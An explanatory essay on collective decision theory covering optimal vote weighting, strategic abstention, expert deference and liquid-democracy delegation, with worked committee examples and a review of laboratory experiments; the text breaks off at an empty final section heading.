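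The fraction q/(1 − q) is the odds that the member's signal is right. If q is 0.8, signal a is four times as likely in state a as in state b. Signals are independent given the state, so an observer who saw them all would multiply the odds of the members who saw a, do the same for those who saw b, and choose the side with the larger product. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the side with more total weight wins. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, point out that this follows from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a statistical result on the best way to test one hypothesis against another.

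A member who does no better than a coin toss (q = 0.5) gets no weight. As q approaches 1, the weight grows without limit, so a member who knows the state should decide alone. The earlier definition of efficiency is therefore a special case of this one.

Members with weak signals still deserve some weight. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) gives an example in which two members have precision 0.9 and three have 0.6. One of the better members deciding alone is right with probability 0.9, and a simple majority of all five is right with probability 0.877. Under the best weights, the two better members decide when they agree, and a majority of the other three decides when they disagree. The group is then right with probability 0.927.

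Shapley and Grofman stress that a member's weight depends only on her own precision, although her influence depends on who else is in the group. With precisions 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the third member outweighs the other two together and should decide alone. If the first member's precision rises to 0.65, the other members' weights stay the same, but any two members now outweigh the remaining one, and simple majority becomes the best rule.

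Applying the rule requires knowing the members' precisions. Berend and Kontorovich also study the harder problem of estimating precisions from members' past records.

### Why one vote each is not enough

Dhillon and colleagues give an example with four informed members.

| Precision | Odds of being right | Weight (natural logarithm) | Weight relative to the last member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 1.386 | 3.4 |
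| 0.7 | 2.33 | 0.847 | 2.1 |
| 0.65 | 1.86 | 0.619 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.405 | 1 |

The committee should follow the member who is right with probability 0.8 unless the other three all disagree. Giving that member two votes and the others one each would achieve this, and the committee would then be right with probability 0.821.

With one vote each, no combination of strategies achieves this. Suppose the 0.8 member has seen signal a. If exactly one weaker member has also seen a, A should win, but if that weaker member had seen b instead, B should win. The weaker member's signal must therefore change A's lead by at least two votes, since a change of one could only create or break a tie. Only a sincere voter changes the lead by two, so all three weaker members would have to vote sincerely. But then, when one of them agrees with the 0.8 member and two disagree, the 0.8 member's single vote can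 only produce a tie.

If all four vote sincerely, the committee is right with probability 0.770, which is worse than leaving the decision to the 0.8 member. Without delegation, according to Dhillon and colleagues, the committee does best when the 0.6 member abstains. The other three then decide by majority and are right with probability 0.807.

The remaining loss of 0.014 comes entirely from cases in which the 0.7 and 0.65 members disagree with the 0.8 member and outvote him. They should outvote him only if the 0.6 member agrees with them, but she abstains, so the vote doesn't reveal her opinion.

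Sometimes a voter can abstain without the committee losing any useful information. Suppose two experts have precision 0.8 and two non-experts have precision 0.6. If all four vote, they are right with probability 0.788, partly because the non-experts can force a tie when both experts agree. If one non-expert abstains, the probability rises to 0.832, the highest possible with all four signals. The abstainer's signal could matter only when the experts disagree. If the non-experts then agree with each other, one of their votes is enough. If they disagree, the four signals favour neither option.

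Giving each expert two votes and each non-expert one would also be an optimal rule for this committee. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich find that strategic abstention is likely to help most when an optimal rule gives some members half the weight of others.

Another solution, analysed in *Weighting Votes, Rule Complexity and Information Aggregation* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and colleagues, 2023), is to let each member cast any fraction of a vote for either option. When the states are equally likely, there is an efficient equilibrium in which a member with precision q casts a fraction proportional to log(q/(1 − q)). Members with the highest possible precision cast a full vote and everyone else casts less, but nobody abstains completely. Each member needs to know only her own precision and the highest possible one.

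### Two equilibria in a committee of three

The smallest committee in which choosing whether to vote or abstain is a coordination problem has one expert and two non-experts. *Let the Experts Decide?* (Morton and Tyran, 2008) analyses this case for standing committees, whose members know how well informed their colleagues are. The table gives the probability of a right decision when the expert votes sincerely and each non-expert either votes sincerely or abstains. The last two columns use q = 0.6.

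| Non-experts who vote | Probability of a right decision | r = 0.8 | r = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | r | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| One | (r + q)/2 | 0.7 | 0.625 |
| Both | q² + 2rq(1 − q) | 0.744 | 0.672 |

Morton and Tyran show that "none" and "both" are equilibria for every r above q, and that "one" never is.

If everyone votes, a non-expert is pivotal only when the expert and the other non-expert disagree. Knowing that they disagree does not tell her which option the expert chose, so she cannot side with the expert. Disagreement is equally likely in both states, so her own signal is still right with probability q, and voting is better than leaving the tie to a coin toss. The same holds for the expert, who breaks a tie correctly with probability r.

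Suppose only the expert votes. A non-expert can change the result only by voting against the expert, which produces a tie that a coin toss decides. With r = 0.8 and q = 0.6, the expert is right in 73% of such disagreements, and the coin toss in only 50%. The non-expert should abstain for the same reason as in the swing voter's curse, although here the expert may be wrong.

Morton and Tyran assume that members who vote follow their signals. A result from Dhillon and colleagues justifies this assumption. They call a strategy neutral if it treats the two options alike, which without delegation means either voting sincerely or always abstaining. A member always has a neutral best reply if the states are equally likely, there are no partisans, and everyone else uses a neutral strategy. Under these conditions, checking whether a combination of neutral strategies is an equilibrium only requires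 comparing sincere voting with abstention for each member.

Which equilibrium is better depends on a single case. If at least one non-expert agrees with the expert, the expert's option wins whether or not the non-experts vote. Their votes matter only when both disagree with the expert, so the question is whether two agreeing non-experts are more reliable than one expert. Their combined odds of being right are (q/(1 − q))², against r/(1 − r) for the expert. Everyone voting is therefore better exactly when the expert's optimal weight is less than twice a non-expert's, or when

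r < q²/(q² + (1 − q)²).

The boundary is 0.692 for q = 0.6, 0.845 for q = 0.7 and 0.988 for q = 0.9. Two colleagues who are each right 90% of the time should therefore defer to a third only if the third is right more than 98.8% of the time.

In this committee, the better equilibrium always makes the best possible use of the three signals. But the members may be in the worse equilibrium, and none of them can improve the outcome by acting alone. With r = 0.8, the probability of a correct decision is 0.744 if everyone votes. It falls to 0.7 if one non-expert abstains and rises to 0.8 only if both do. With r = 0.65, the probability is 0.65 if only the expert votes. It falls to 0.625 if one non-expert also votes, but rises to 0.672 if both do.

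The tests that ruled out bad equilibria in the committee of nine are less help here. Both equilibria are strict, so they survive rare mistakes. They also survive the elimination of dominated strategies, because sincere voting is a non-expert's only best reply when the other two vote sincerely, and abstaining is her only best reply when the expert votes and the other non-expert abstains. The two non-experts could still escape the worse equilibrium by changing their strategies together. Unlike the non-experts in the committee of nine, they do not need different roles, so a shared rule such as "leave it to the expert" would be enough. Morton and Tyran tested in the laboratory whether people choose the right rule for the case.

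Members may not know exactly how good the expert is. With q = 0.6, the probability of a correct decision is 0.36 + 0.48r if everyone votes and r if only the expert votes. Both expressions are linear in r, so only the non-experts' average estimate of r matters, and abstaining is better if that estimate is above 0.692. Deferring to an expert who is barely better than they are lowers the probability of a correct decision by at most 0.048, while voting when the expert is nearly infallible lowers it by almost 0.16.

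### Moving part of the way

With four non-experts, the committee can also stop halfway between the two plans. Let q be 0.6 and r be 0.8.

| Non-experts who vote | Probability of a right decision | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.7 | No |
| 2 | 0.744 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.72 | No |
| 4 | 0.752 | Yes |

The probability of a correct decision falls whenever a new voter makes the total number of votes even and rises whenever one makes it odd. *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members* (Feld and Grofman, 1984) explains why it rises. Adding a member to an even-numbered group improves its decisions even if she is the least competent, provided she is right more than half the time, because her vote changes the result only when it breaks a tie that a coin toss would otherwise decide. For this reason, leaving the decision to the experts is not always an equilibrium.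 Morton and Tyran show that if two equally good experts both vote, a single non-expert should vote too, since she can change the result only when they disagree.

In the committee of five, it is an equilibrium for two non-experts to vote and two to abstain, but the committee is then less likely to decide correctly than if all four voted or all four abstained. If everyone votes at first, persuading two non-experts to leave the decision to better-informed colleagues lowers the probability of a correct decision from 0.752 to 0.744. The probability rises to 0.8 only if the other two abstain as well.

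Adding the first pair of non-experts makes the committee less likely to be right, while adding the second pair makes it more likely. A pair changes the result only if its members agree and the existing voters favor the other side by one vote. Two non-experts who agree are right with odds of 2.25 to 1. The first pair overrules the expert alone, whose odds are 4 to 1. The second pair overrules a two-to-one majority among the expert and the first pair, which is right with odds of only about 2.04 to 1.

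Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, in *Are Two Better than One?*, prove that adding two members to an odd-numbered group improves its majority decisions if the new members' combined optimal weight exceeds that of any existing member. This condition is not necessary, because the second pair helps even though two non-experts together weigh less than the expert.

Even the best of the three equilibria is not quite efficient. The expert's vote should count as much as 3.4 non-expert votes, so the expert should lose only when all four non-experts disagree with the expert. A committee that followed this rule would be right with probability 0.805 instead of 0.8. The committee cannot follow it when each member has one vote, for the same reason as in the four-member example. As in the committee of nine, there is also an equilibrium in which all four non-experts always vote A, and the committee is right only half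 the time.

With enough non-experts, the committee does better when everyone votes than when only the expert does. If everyone votes, the probability of a correct decision is 0.794 with ten non-experts, slightly below the expert's 0.8, but it rises to 0.806 with twelve and about 0.98 with a hundred, consistent with Condorcet's theorem. Yet even with a hundred non-experts, it is still an equilibrium for all of them to abstain, and the committee is then right only 80% of the time. A single non-expert who started to vote could affect the result only by tying with the better-informed expert.

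## How the option to delegate changes the game

A non-expert who abstains leaves the decision to members who know more, but she cannot give them her vote. Dhillon and colleagues compare this with liquid democracy, in which each member may vote, abstain or delegate her vote to any other member. The delegate casts it together with his own or passes both on to someone else. If members delegate in a circle, their votes count as abstentions.

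### An action that is right in both states

In the committee of nine, a vote for A raises A's lead by one and a vote for B lowers it by one, whatever the state. A sincere vote moves the lead in the right direction only when the voter's signal is correct. Delegating to the expert raises A's lead by one in state a and lowers it by one in state b, because the expert knows the state.

Without delegation, elimination stopped because voting A, abstaining and voting B were each a non-expert's only best reply to some combination of choices by the other three members. The next table shows what happens in the same three cases if she delegates to the expert.

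| Net vote for A of the other three | Only best reply without delegation | A's lead in state a if she delegates | A's lead in state b if she delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | Vote A | 1 | −3 |
| −2 | Abstain | 2 | −2 |
| −1 | Vote B | 3 | −1 |

The right option wins in every row. Delegating always does as well as the best reply, and the non-expert does not need to know which row she is in.

In other cases, delegating beats everything else she could do. Suppose two of the others always vote B and the third votes sincerely with q = 0.6. Without delegation, she should vote sincerely too, and the committee is right with probability 0.84. If she delegates to the expert, the committee is always right.

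As long as the expert votes for the right option, a non-expert can never do better than by delegating to her. Delegating gives the right option the non-expert's own vote and any votes that others have delegated to the non-expert, and no other strategy can give it more votes.

Elimination therefore takes two rounds. The first determines how the partisans and the expert vote, as it did without delegation. The second eliminates every strategy for the non-experts except delegating to the expert, who then casts five votes. A wins by seven votes in state a, and B wins by three in state b. The margins are the same as when the expert announces the state and the non-experts follow her, but delegation doesn't depend on how the non-experts interpret an announcement.

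The committee is no more accurate than under the ten efficient arrangements without delegation. But now all four non-experts do the same thing, and each only has to believe that the expert will vote for the right option. None has to predict what the other non-experts will do.

However, the worst equilibrium still exists when delegation is allowed. If all four non-experts always vote A and one of them switches to delegating to the expert, A still wins by three votes to two in state b, so nobody gains by changing. The first round of elimination doesn't remove this equilibrium, because at that stage the expert might still misuse the votes she receives. The second round does, so the prediction depends on non-experts taking one step of reasoning about the expert.

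### The general result

Proposition 5 of Dhillon and colleagues states that the game with delegation is dominance solvable, with the right outcome in both states, under three conditions:

- there is at least one fully informed expert (k ≥ 1);
- there are at least k + z + 1 non-experts;
- the experts and either group of partisans together make up no more than half the committee.

The third condition follows from the second, since it amounts to u ≥ k + z. The second is stronger than necessary. Any non-expert's strategy that survives the second round must do exactly as well as delegating to an expert against every combination that survived the first round, since otherwise delegating would weakly dominate it. If the non-experts in any surviving combination switch to delegation one at a time, no switch changes the probability of a right decision, so that probability was already as high as when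 all the non-experts delegate. If the number of independents exceeds the partisans' lead, this probability is 1.

The game is therefore solvable, with the right outcome, whenever an expert is fully informed and the independents outnumber the partisans' lead. If the example had two non-experts instead of four, the proposition would not apply, but the expert's three votes would still beat a lead of two.

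The expert also does not have to be certain. Dhillon and colleagues note that her signal only has to outweigh those of all the other independents combined, where the optimal weight on a signal of precision q is log(q/(1 − q)). When four non-experts of precision 0.6 agree, the odds that they are right are 1.5⁴ to 1, or about 5 to 1, so the expert needs a precision above 0.835. With eight such non-experts she needs 0.962, and with four of precision 0.8 she needs 0.996. An expert this good should follow her own signal whatever she infers from being pivotal, and the others should delegate to her whatever their signals are. The committee is then right as often as she is, which is the best it could do even if it pooled all the signals.

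This extension requires the states to be equally likely, an assumption missing from the paper's statement of it. Suppose state a has a prior probability of 0.9 and an expert of precision 0.85 sees signal b. State a is still more likely, at odds of 9 to 5.7, so voting for B cannot be her dominant strategy. In general, voting with her signal is dominant only if the signal outweighs the prior as well as the other signals.

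The non-experts must also be able to delegate to the expert. In the paper's version of representative democracy, members can delegate only to people on a fixed list. If the list for the committee of nine consists of the expert and one partisan from each side, the game is solvable and the expert decides. If a non-expert replaces the expert on the list, the non-experts again have to divide up roles, and the game is not solvable.

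### Moving a vote and removing it

Abstaining removes a vote from the count, while delegating gives it to someone else. If the four non-experts abstain, the expert has only one vote and cannot overcome the partisans' lead of two, but if they delegate to her, she has five votes and can.

The difference also shows in the earlier condition for an efficient vote, |z + m| < k. If d non-experts delegate to experts, they act as d additional experts, and the condition becomes

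|z + m| < k + d,

where m is the net vote for A of the non-experts who vote themselves. In the committee of nine, two delegations are enough if the other two non-experts abstain. Once three delegate, the fourth can do anything without affecting the outcome.

*Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) relays the idea that abstaining in effect delegates to all the other voters, whereas delegation under liquid democracy goes to the experts. That makes abstention the safer choice when many voters have useful information. In the committee of nine, abstention is a poor choice because four of the other eight members are partisans.

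Dhillon and colleagues add that participation is higher with delegation, because every vote counts for one option or the other. They say that every efficient equilibrium without delegation, by contrast, involves substantial abstention. This is not quite right, since four of the ten efficient arrangements involve no abstention.

Delegation also lets members with no information improve the committee's decision. Without delegation, the committee with precisions 0.8, 0.7, 0.65 and 0.6 was right with probability at most 0.807, because its best member had one vote and needed two. If a fifth member with no information joins and delegates to the best member, the probability rises to 0.821, the highest possible with those signals. The paper requires three such members in this example, but one is enough.

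### When the expert is not good enough

The best equilibrium with delegation is at least as good as the best one without it, however well informed the members are. Dhillon and colleagues show this in their Proposition 1. It follows from McLennan's argument, because members who may delegate can still do everything they could before. But when no member's signal outweighs the rest, reaching the best equilibrium can again require similar members to act differently from one another.

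Proposition 3 shows this for a committee with no partisans, equally likely states, one expert of precision r and an even number of non-experts of precision q. It covers equilibria in which everyone uses a neutral strategy. Delegating to the same person after either signal now counts as neutral. Let w be the expert's optimal weight divided by a non-expert's, so the expert's signal is worth w non-expert signals.

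Suppose the expert holds v votes. A non-expert who votes sincerely can change the result by delegating only if she disagrees with the expert and the other votes are tied. In that case, her side has v + 1 more non-expert signals than the expert's side, so she should delegate if w is at least v + 1. In the best neutral equilibrium, non-experts delegate until the expert holds w votes, rounded down, or a majority of all the votes if that is fewer. The rest vote sincerely, and nobody delegates if w is below 2.

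The committee in the paper's example has one expert of precision 0.7 and eight non-experts of precision 0.6. Here w is about 2.09, so exactly one non-expert should delegate. The table compares this with other possibilities.

| What the members do | Probability of a right decision | Equilibrium with delegation? |
|---|---|---|
| All vote sincerely | 0.757 | No |
| One non-expert delegates to the expert | 0.759 | Yes |
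| Two delegate to the expert | 0.741 | No |
| Two delegate to the expert, three delegate to the other three non-experts | 0.720 | Yes |
| All delegate to the expert | 0.700 | Yes |
| All, including the expert, delegate to the same non-expert | 0.600 | Yes |

Any of the eight non-experts could be the one who delegates. Exactly one delegation gains the committee only 0.002, while one too many loses it about 0.017. A committee that cannot assign the role would do better to vote sincerely without delegating, which is an equilibrium when the rules forbid delegation.

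The fourth row shows how over-delegation can sustain itself. The expert holds three votes, which would be too many if the other voters held one each. But the remaining non-experts have paired up, so three of them hold two votes each. The expert therefore loses only if all three disagree with the expert, which is the right rule for these four signals. The loss comes from the other five members, whose signals never enter the vote. None of them can do better by taking her vote back, because that would distort the relative weights of the four who vote.

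In the last two rows, one person holds all nine votes, and no other member can change the result alone. Campbell, Casella and colleagues (2022) point out in *Liquid Democracy. Two Experiments on Delegation in Voting* that members should delegate sparingly even when they identify the experts correctly, because delegation reduces the number of independent sources of information. The subjects in their experiments delegated too much.

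Members can sometimes do slightly better by delegating after only one of the two signals. Suppose a committee has one expert with precision 0.8 and four non-experts with precision 0.6. In the best neutral equilibrium, the expert decides. Dhillon and colleagues construct a better equilibrium, in which two non-experts vote A after signal a and delegate to each other after signal b. The other two vote B after signal b and delegate to the expert after signal a. This raises the probability of a right decision only from 0.8 to 0.8027 and requires a lot of coordination.

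### When members do not know whom to trust

The dominance argument also requires non-experts to know who the expert is. If a non-expert in the original committee of nine could not tell the expert from the four partisans and delegated to one of the five at random, she would give A another vote three times out of five.

Dhillon and colleagues show that even when members' types are private, the best equilibrium with delegation is at least as good as the best one without it. In their example, one of three members is a partisan, equally likely to support either option. Each of the other two may be fully informed, uninformed or a partisan of either side. In one equilibrium, an uninformed member delegates to the other member who might be informed. If that other member is a partisan, delegating does no harm on average, because the partisan is as likely to support the right option as the wrong one.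 If each of the two is informed with probability 0.4, uninformed with probability 0.4 and a partisan with probability 0.2, delegation raises the probability of a right decision from 0.70 to 0.78.

When both are uninformed, they delegate to each other and neither vote counts. *Cycles in Liquid Democracy* (2026) argues that such circles arise naturally among rational users of real platforms. Delegations on these platforms are often standing instructions that apply only when the voter does not vote, so a circle of them matters only if nobody in it votes.

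Partisans never delegate to an independent, but people with milder preferences may. Malenko and Malenko (2025) study investors with such preferences in *Voting Choice*. Fund managers traditionally voted their clients' shares, but BlackRock began to offer clients a choice in 2021. By the third quarter of 2025, investors with over $800 billion in eligible assets had chosen to vote directly.

In the model, a good proposal is worth 1 to every investor and a bad one −1, and approval gives each investor an additional private payoff x, which may be negative. If all investors have the same preferences and information costs nothing, the share of votes they delegate in equilibrium is also the best share for them. This no longer holds when their preferences differ. Suppose only the manager has information, and her signal is right with probability p. When his vote is decisive, an investor with a positive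 x gains x on average by voting in favour and (2p − 1 + x)/2 by delegating, because the proposal then passes only after a favourable signal. He should therefore delegate if x is at most 2p − 1, and the same limit applies to the absolute value of a negative x.

Investors can delegate too little because each weighs only his own payoff, although delegating also gives everyone else a better-informed vote. In the version of the paper forthcoming in the *Review of Financial Studies*, Malenko and Malenko give an example with five investors and p = 0.75. When 60% of investors are moderate enough to delegate, the average payoff is 0.252, just above the 0.25 investors would get if the manager cast all the votes. When preferences are more dispersed and only 30% delegate, the average falls to 0.241. Investors can also delegate too much, because those who keep their votes tend to oppose the manager's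 position in a close vote, and one more delegated vote counts against them.

When information is costly, delegation can become a coordination problem even among investors who agree. Malenko and Malenko show that "everyone delegates" and "nobody delegates" are both equilibria. A manager who expects to cast few votes has little reason to investigate, and investors have no reason to delegate to a manager who has not investigated. In the committee of nine, delegating is dominant partly because the expert knows the state regardless of how many votes she receives.

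Large groups raise a different worry, that a few people will accumulate too many votes. One professor in the German Pirate Party received so many delegations that *Der Spiegel* compared his vote to a decree. *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) starts from a negative result by Kahng and colleagues, who assumed that voters delegate only to more competent people in their social network. They showed that any rule based on such local information that improves decisions in some large groups makes them noticeably worse in others.

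Berinsky and colleagues replace these worst cases with random behaviour. Each voter delegates with some probability, without reasoning strategically, and the chance of choosing a particular delegate depends on both people's competence. Delegation does no harm in large groups if the largest number of votes held by one person grows more slowly than the group and delegation raises the average competence behind the votes by at least a fixed amount. Several plausible patterns of delegation meet both conditions, including one in which less competent people delegate more often but choose their delegates at random.

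They also ran six experiments with 168 people in groups that already knew one another. Participants delegated 47% of the time, less competent people did so more often, and they tended to choose more competent delegates. Overall, delegation made the groups more accurate, although in one experiment a single participant received over half the votes. Concentrating votes is dangerous when it excludes the useful information that many people hold. In the committee of nine, though, the expert's majority of five votes allows the committee to be right in both states.

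## What groups do in laboratory experiments

The committee of nine has good and bad equilibria, and theory alone does not determine which one its members would reach. In a laboratory, researchers control what each participant knows and pay everyone for correct decisions, so they can compare what people do with a calculated equilibrium.

### Voting against the partisans' favourite

In *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2010), Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey tested Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model with groups of seven. Each participant had a one in four chance of learning the state for certain and otherwise learned nothing. A computer played the partisans, casting zero, two or four votes for the same option, and the participants knew how many. Everyone earned more if the group chose correctly. The two states were equally likely in some sessions, while in others the partisans' option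 was right with probability 5/9.

When the states are equally likely and there are no partisans, uninformed participants should always abstain. With partisans, they should sometimes vote against the partisans' option and otherwise abstain, voting about a third of the time when there are two partisans and about three quarters of the time when there are four. If all the uninformed abstained, the group would be right with probability 0.70 against two partisans and 0.52 against four. If they followed the equilibrium strategy, the probability would be about 0.85 in both cases.

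Participants' behavior shifted in the predicted direction. Most of the uninformed abstained when there were no partisans, and they voted against the partisans more often as the number of partisans grew, even when the partisans' option was more likely to be right. They did not compensate fully for the partisans, and some behaved quite differently from others, but accuracy, turnout and winning margins came close to the predictions.

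Partial compensation still helps a lot. Suppose the four non-experts in the committee of nine have uninformative signals. In the symmetric equilibrium, each votes B half the time and otherwise abstains, and the committee is right with probability 0.81. If they vote B only a quarter of the time, the probability is 0.72, still much better than the 0.5 when they always abstain.

The experiment shows that people can roughly find a good mix of voting and abstaining, but its design could not test whether a group would get stuck in the worst equilibrium of the committee of nine, where all the non-experts vote A. Because the number of informed voters was random, an uninformed participant could still be pivotal when all the other uninformed participants voted with the partisans, but only if the partisans were wrong. It was therefore not an equilibrium for all the uninformed participants to vote with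 the partisans.

### Leaving it to the experts

Morton and Tyran also tested their committees without partisans in the laboratory. In these committees, everyone votes in one equilibrium, and the less informed members abstain in another. Abstaining is better only when the gap in information is large.

Morton and Tyran found that when the gap in information between members was large, groups largely coordinated on the better equilibrium, in which the less informed abstain. When the gap was smaller and everyone should have voted, many of the less informed still abstained. Participants therefore did not reliably pick the better of the two equilibria. The less informed may just have had a habit of abstaining, which happened to be the better choice when the gap was large.

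Morton and Tyran also found more direct evidence of such a habit, as less informed voters sometimes coordinated on an outcome that was not an equilibrium. Morton and Tyran suggest that "letting the experts" decide is a likely voting norm. This norm matches the equilibrium in some committees but not in others. For example, in a committee of two equally good experts and one non-expert, the non-expert should vote to break the experts' ties.

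Still, the norm is reasonable for two non-experts who are unsure how good their one expert is, because deferring to an expert who is barely better than they are does much less harm than failing to defer to one who is almost always right.

In *Expert Information and Majority Decisions* (2017), Kawamura and Vlaseros found similar deference when nobody could abstain. All committee members saw the same expert opinion, which was more accurate than any member's private signal but less accurate than a large committee's combined signals. Many participants followed the expert even when their own signal contradicted the expert's opinion, and did so more often than was good for the group. In large committees, the expert's opinion made decisions considerably worse. Many participants also greatly underestimated how much a group gains by combining its members' signals, so they may not have realised how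 much their deference harmed the group's decisions.

Other experiments found too little abstention. In *The curse of uninformed voting* (2016), Grosser and Seebauer let members of groups of three or seven buy an imperfect signal before voting. Members bought signals more often when they had to vote than when they could abstain. Even when they could abstain, many members who had bought no signal voted, and the groups decided poorly. Mengel and Rivas (2017) found too little abstention and repeated signs of random behaviour in elections where one option was more likely to be right from the outset, according to *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (Mooers, Campbell and colleagues, 2026).

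These results may be compatible. Morton and Tyran's participants could see that someone else was better informed. In Grosser and Seebauer's experiment, nobody was assigned to be an expert, so a member who had not bought a signal did not know whether others had. People may be more willing to abstain when they know whom they are leaving the decision to. But the experiments also differ in other ways, including the cost of information and the prior, so comparing them cannot show whether this explains the different results.

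### Delegation, abstention and universal voting

Mooers and colleagues compared abstaining with delegating one's vote, in the latest version of the liquid democracy study by Campbell and colleagues. They recruited 300 people, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College, and ran the sessions over Zoom. In each round, a group had to decide which of two boxes, green or purple, held a prize. Both boxes were equally likely to hold it, there were no partisans, and each participant received a private message suggesting a colour.

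Groups had either five members, one of them an expert, or fifteen members, three of them experts. An expert's message was right with probability 0.7. A non-expert's message was right with a probability drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 0.7, which only she knew. Experts had to vote. Under one rule, non-experts could either vote or delegate to an expert, whom the computer picked at random if there were three. Under the other, they could either vote or abstain.

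In equilibrium, a non-expert votes if her message is reliable enough and otherwise delegates or abstains. The table gives the predictions for the best symmetric equilibrium under each rule.

| Members | Rule | Non-experts who should delegate or abstain | Probability of a right decision | If everyone votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Delegation | 21.5% | 0.731 | 0.717 |
| 5 | Abstention | 40% | 0.724 | 0.717 |
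| 15 | Delegation | 16% | 0.843 | 0.832 |
| 15 | Abstention | 40% | 0.849 | 0.832 |

Delegation should be less common than abstention because it shifts the balance of votes more. In a group of five, if two members delegate to the expert, the expert has three votes and the other two members can no longer affect the result. If two members abstain instead, the other two non-experts can still outvote the expert.

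Participants played 40 rounds and earned $25.50 on average, including $5 for showing up. After each round, they learned where the prize was and how many votes each box had received. Mooers and colleagues ran the experiment in two designs with 150 people each. In the second design, anyone who delegated or abstained also had to say how they would vote if the computer required everyone to vote, which let the researchers observe all the votes under universal voting. In each design, groups of five made 240 decisions under each rule, and groups of fifteen made 120.

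Participants delegated and abstained less often when their messages were more reliable, and in the last ten rounds of a treatment at least 80% of them behaved consistently with a single cut-off. They abstained about as often as predicted, but delegated between two and three and a half times as often as predicted.

Groups of five have a second equilibrium, in which all the non-experts delegate and the expert decides alone. This doesn't explain the excess delegation, because only seven of the 90 participants in that treatment always delegated. Participants also weren't responding sensibly to one another, since a non-expert has less reason to delegate when the others delegate a lot.

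### How much accuracy was lost

The evidence on accuracy is much weaker than the evidence on behaviour. In three of the four comparisons, groups that could delegate were right less often than they would have been if everyone had voted. Groups that could abstain were right as often as they would have been if everyone had voted, or slightly more often. None of these differences was statistically significant.

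The experiment was unlikely to detect a benefit from delegation. In a group of five, the best equilibrium with delegation is only 0.014 more accurate than universal voting. With 240 independent decisions, the standard error of a measured accuracy of about 0.72 is 0.029, twice as large as that gain. Delegating too much also lowers accuracy only slightly. If non-experts delegated half the time, always when their messages were weakest, a group of five would be right with probability 0.718, almost the same as if everyone voted.

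Mooers and colleagues therefore focused on decisions where two rules gave different results. They repeated the experiment 100,000 times by drawing participants at random from their data, with replacement, to form new groups. Where universal voting and delegation differed, universal voting did better in 70% of the repetitions for groups of five and 67% for groups of fifteen. Where universal voting and abstention differed, universal voting did better in only 44% and 31%, respectively.

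They write in their introduction that universal voting was right in more than two thirds of its disagreements with delegation. This misreads their own result, because two thirds is roughly the share of repetitions in which universal voting won more of the disagreements, by any margin. In groups of five, the most common result was universal voting winning about 54% of the disagreements and delegation 46%. They convert this to 130 right decisions against 110, which wrongly applies the percentages to all 240 decisions. The two rules disagreed in only about a quarter of those, so the difference is closer to five decisions in 240, or two percentage points.

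The repetitions also add no information beyond the original 300 people's data. They show how much the result might vary with a different sample of similar participants, and a 70% share could easily be due to chance. In groups of five, the share was 85% in the first design and 55% in the second. The experiment is good evidence that people delegate too much when experts are only moderately better informed, but weak evidence that this made the groups less accurate.

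Berinsky and colleagues' experimental results were more favourable to delegation, but Mooers and colleagues point out that the improvement over universal voting was not statistically significant there either.

### A task without known probabilities

Committee members rarely know that their information is right with probability 0.55 and the expert's with probability 0.7. Telling participants these numbers may also encourage them to delegate, by leading them to compare themselves with the expert and forget everyone else. Mooers and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which participants had to judge their own abilities.

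The experiment had 550 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants saw 300 moving dots for one second. A small share of the dots moved together to the left or right while the rest moved at random, and participants had to say which way those dots were going. The share moving together was 5% for groups of five and fifteen, and 3% for groups of 125. After answering, each participant chose whether to vote or, depending on the treatment, to delegate or abstain. The experts were the 20% of each group who had done best in the previous 40 tasks. Participants earned money for their own correct answers and for the group's.

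The task was hard, and participants in the smaller groups were right 59% of the time on average. Those labelled as experts were right 63% of the time, compared with 58% for the others, so there was much less to gain by deferring to them than in the first experiment.

Delegation was again much more common than abstention, more than twice as common in groups of five and 60% more common in groups of fifteen. This time the evidence on accuracy was stronger. The researchers simulated repetitions of the experiment by resampling the data, then compared the rules in cases where they led to different decisions. Universal voting was right more often than delegation in 87% of the repetitions for groups of five, 97% for groups of fifteen and 95% for groups of 125. It was right more often than abstention in 58%, 69% and 48%. The figures for groups of 125 deserve less weight because they come from a single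 group under each rule.

Two things may have made delegation harmful here. First, participants judged their own accuracy well on average but overestimated the experts', guessing 71% in the smaller groups when the true figure was 63%. Second, a participant's accuracy hardly predicted whether she voted. In theory, delegation and abstention help because the members with the weakest information withdraw. If people withdraw regardless of how good their information is, the group loses useful votes along with poor ones.

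Delegation did poorly in the dot task, even though the task should have favoured withdrawing. Over all 120 tasks, 9% of participants in the smaller groups did worse than a coin toss, so their votes would have been better left out. In the first experiment, by contrast, every message was right more often than not, so every sincere vote carried some information.

### Why people delegate more than they abstain

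A possible explanation is that abstaining feels like shirking, while delegating to an expert feels responsible. Mooers and colleagues reply that people would then abstain less than predicted, but in the first experiment abstention was close to the predicted rate and delegation was far above it.

Participants might also have worried that too many poorly informed people were voting. This would give them a reason to delegate, which strengthens the experts, and a reason not to abstain. But in the first experiment participants learned after every round how many others had delegated or abstained, unless the computer had required everyone to vote. Someone with this worry should have responded to those numbers, and the researchers found very little sign that people did.

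The favoured explanation is that participants think only about themselves and the expert. If nobody else were voting, a non-expert whose message is right with probability 0.65 would do better to let an expert whose message is right with probability 0.7 decide. Participants find it harder to ignore the other voters when considering abstention, because those voters will decide. The behaviour of well informed non-experts fits this account. In groups of five, 37% of those whose messages were right with probability 0.65 or more delegated, but only 9% abstained. In groups of fifteen, 27% delegated and 13% abstained.

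Participants may also fail to see how much information a group loses when a few people hold most of the votes. Mooers and colleagues suggest testing this separately by having one person distribute votes among computerised experts of known reliability, who always follow their signals. She would have no other people's choices to predict, so if she still gave the best experts too many votes, the mistake would lie in her understanding of how votes combine.

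### The committee of nine as an experiment

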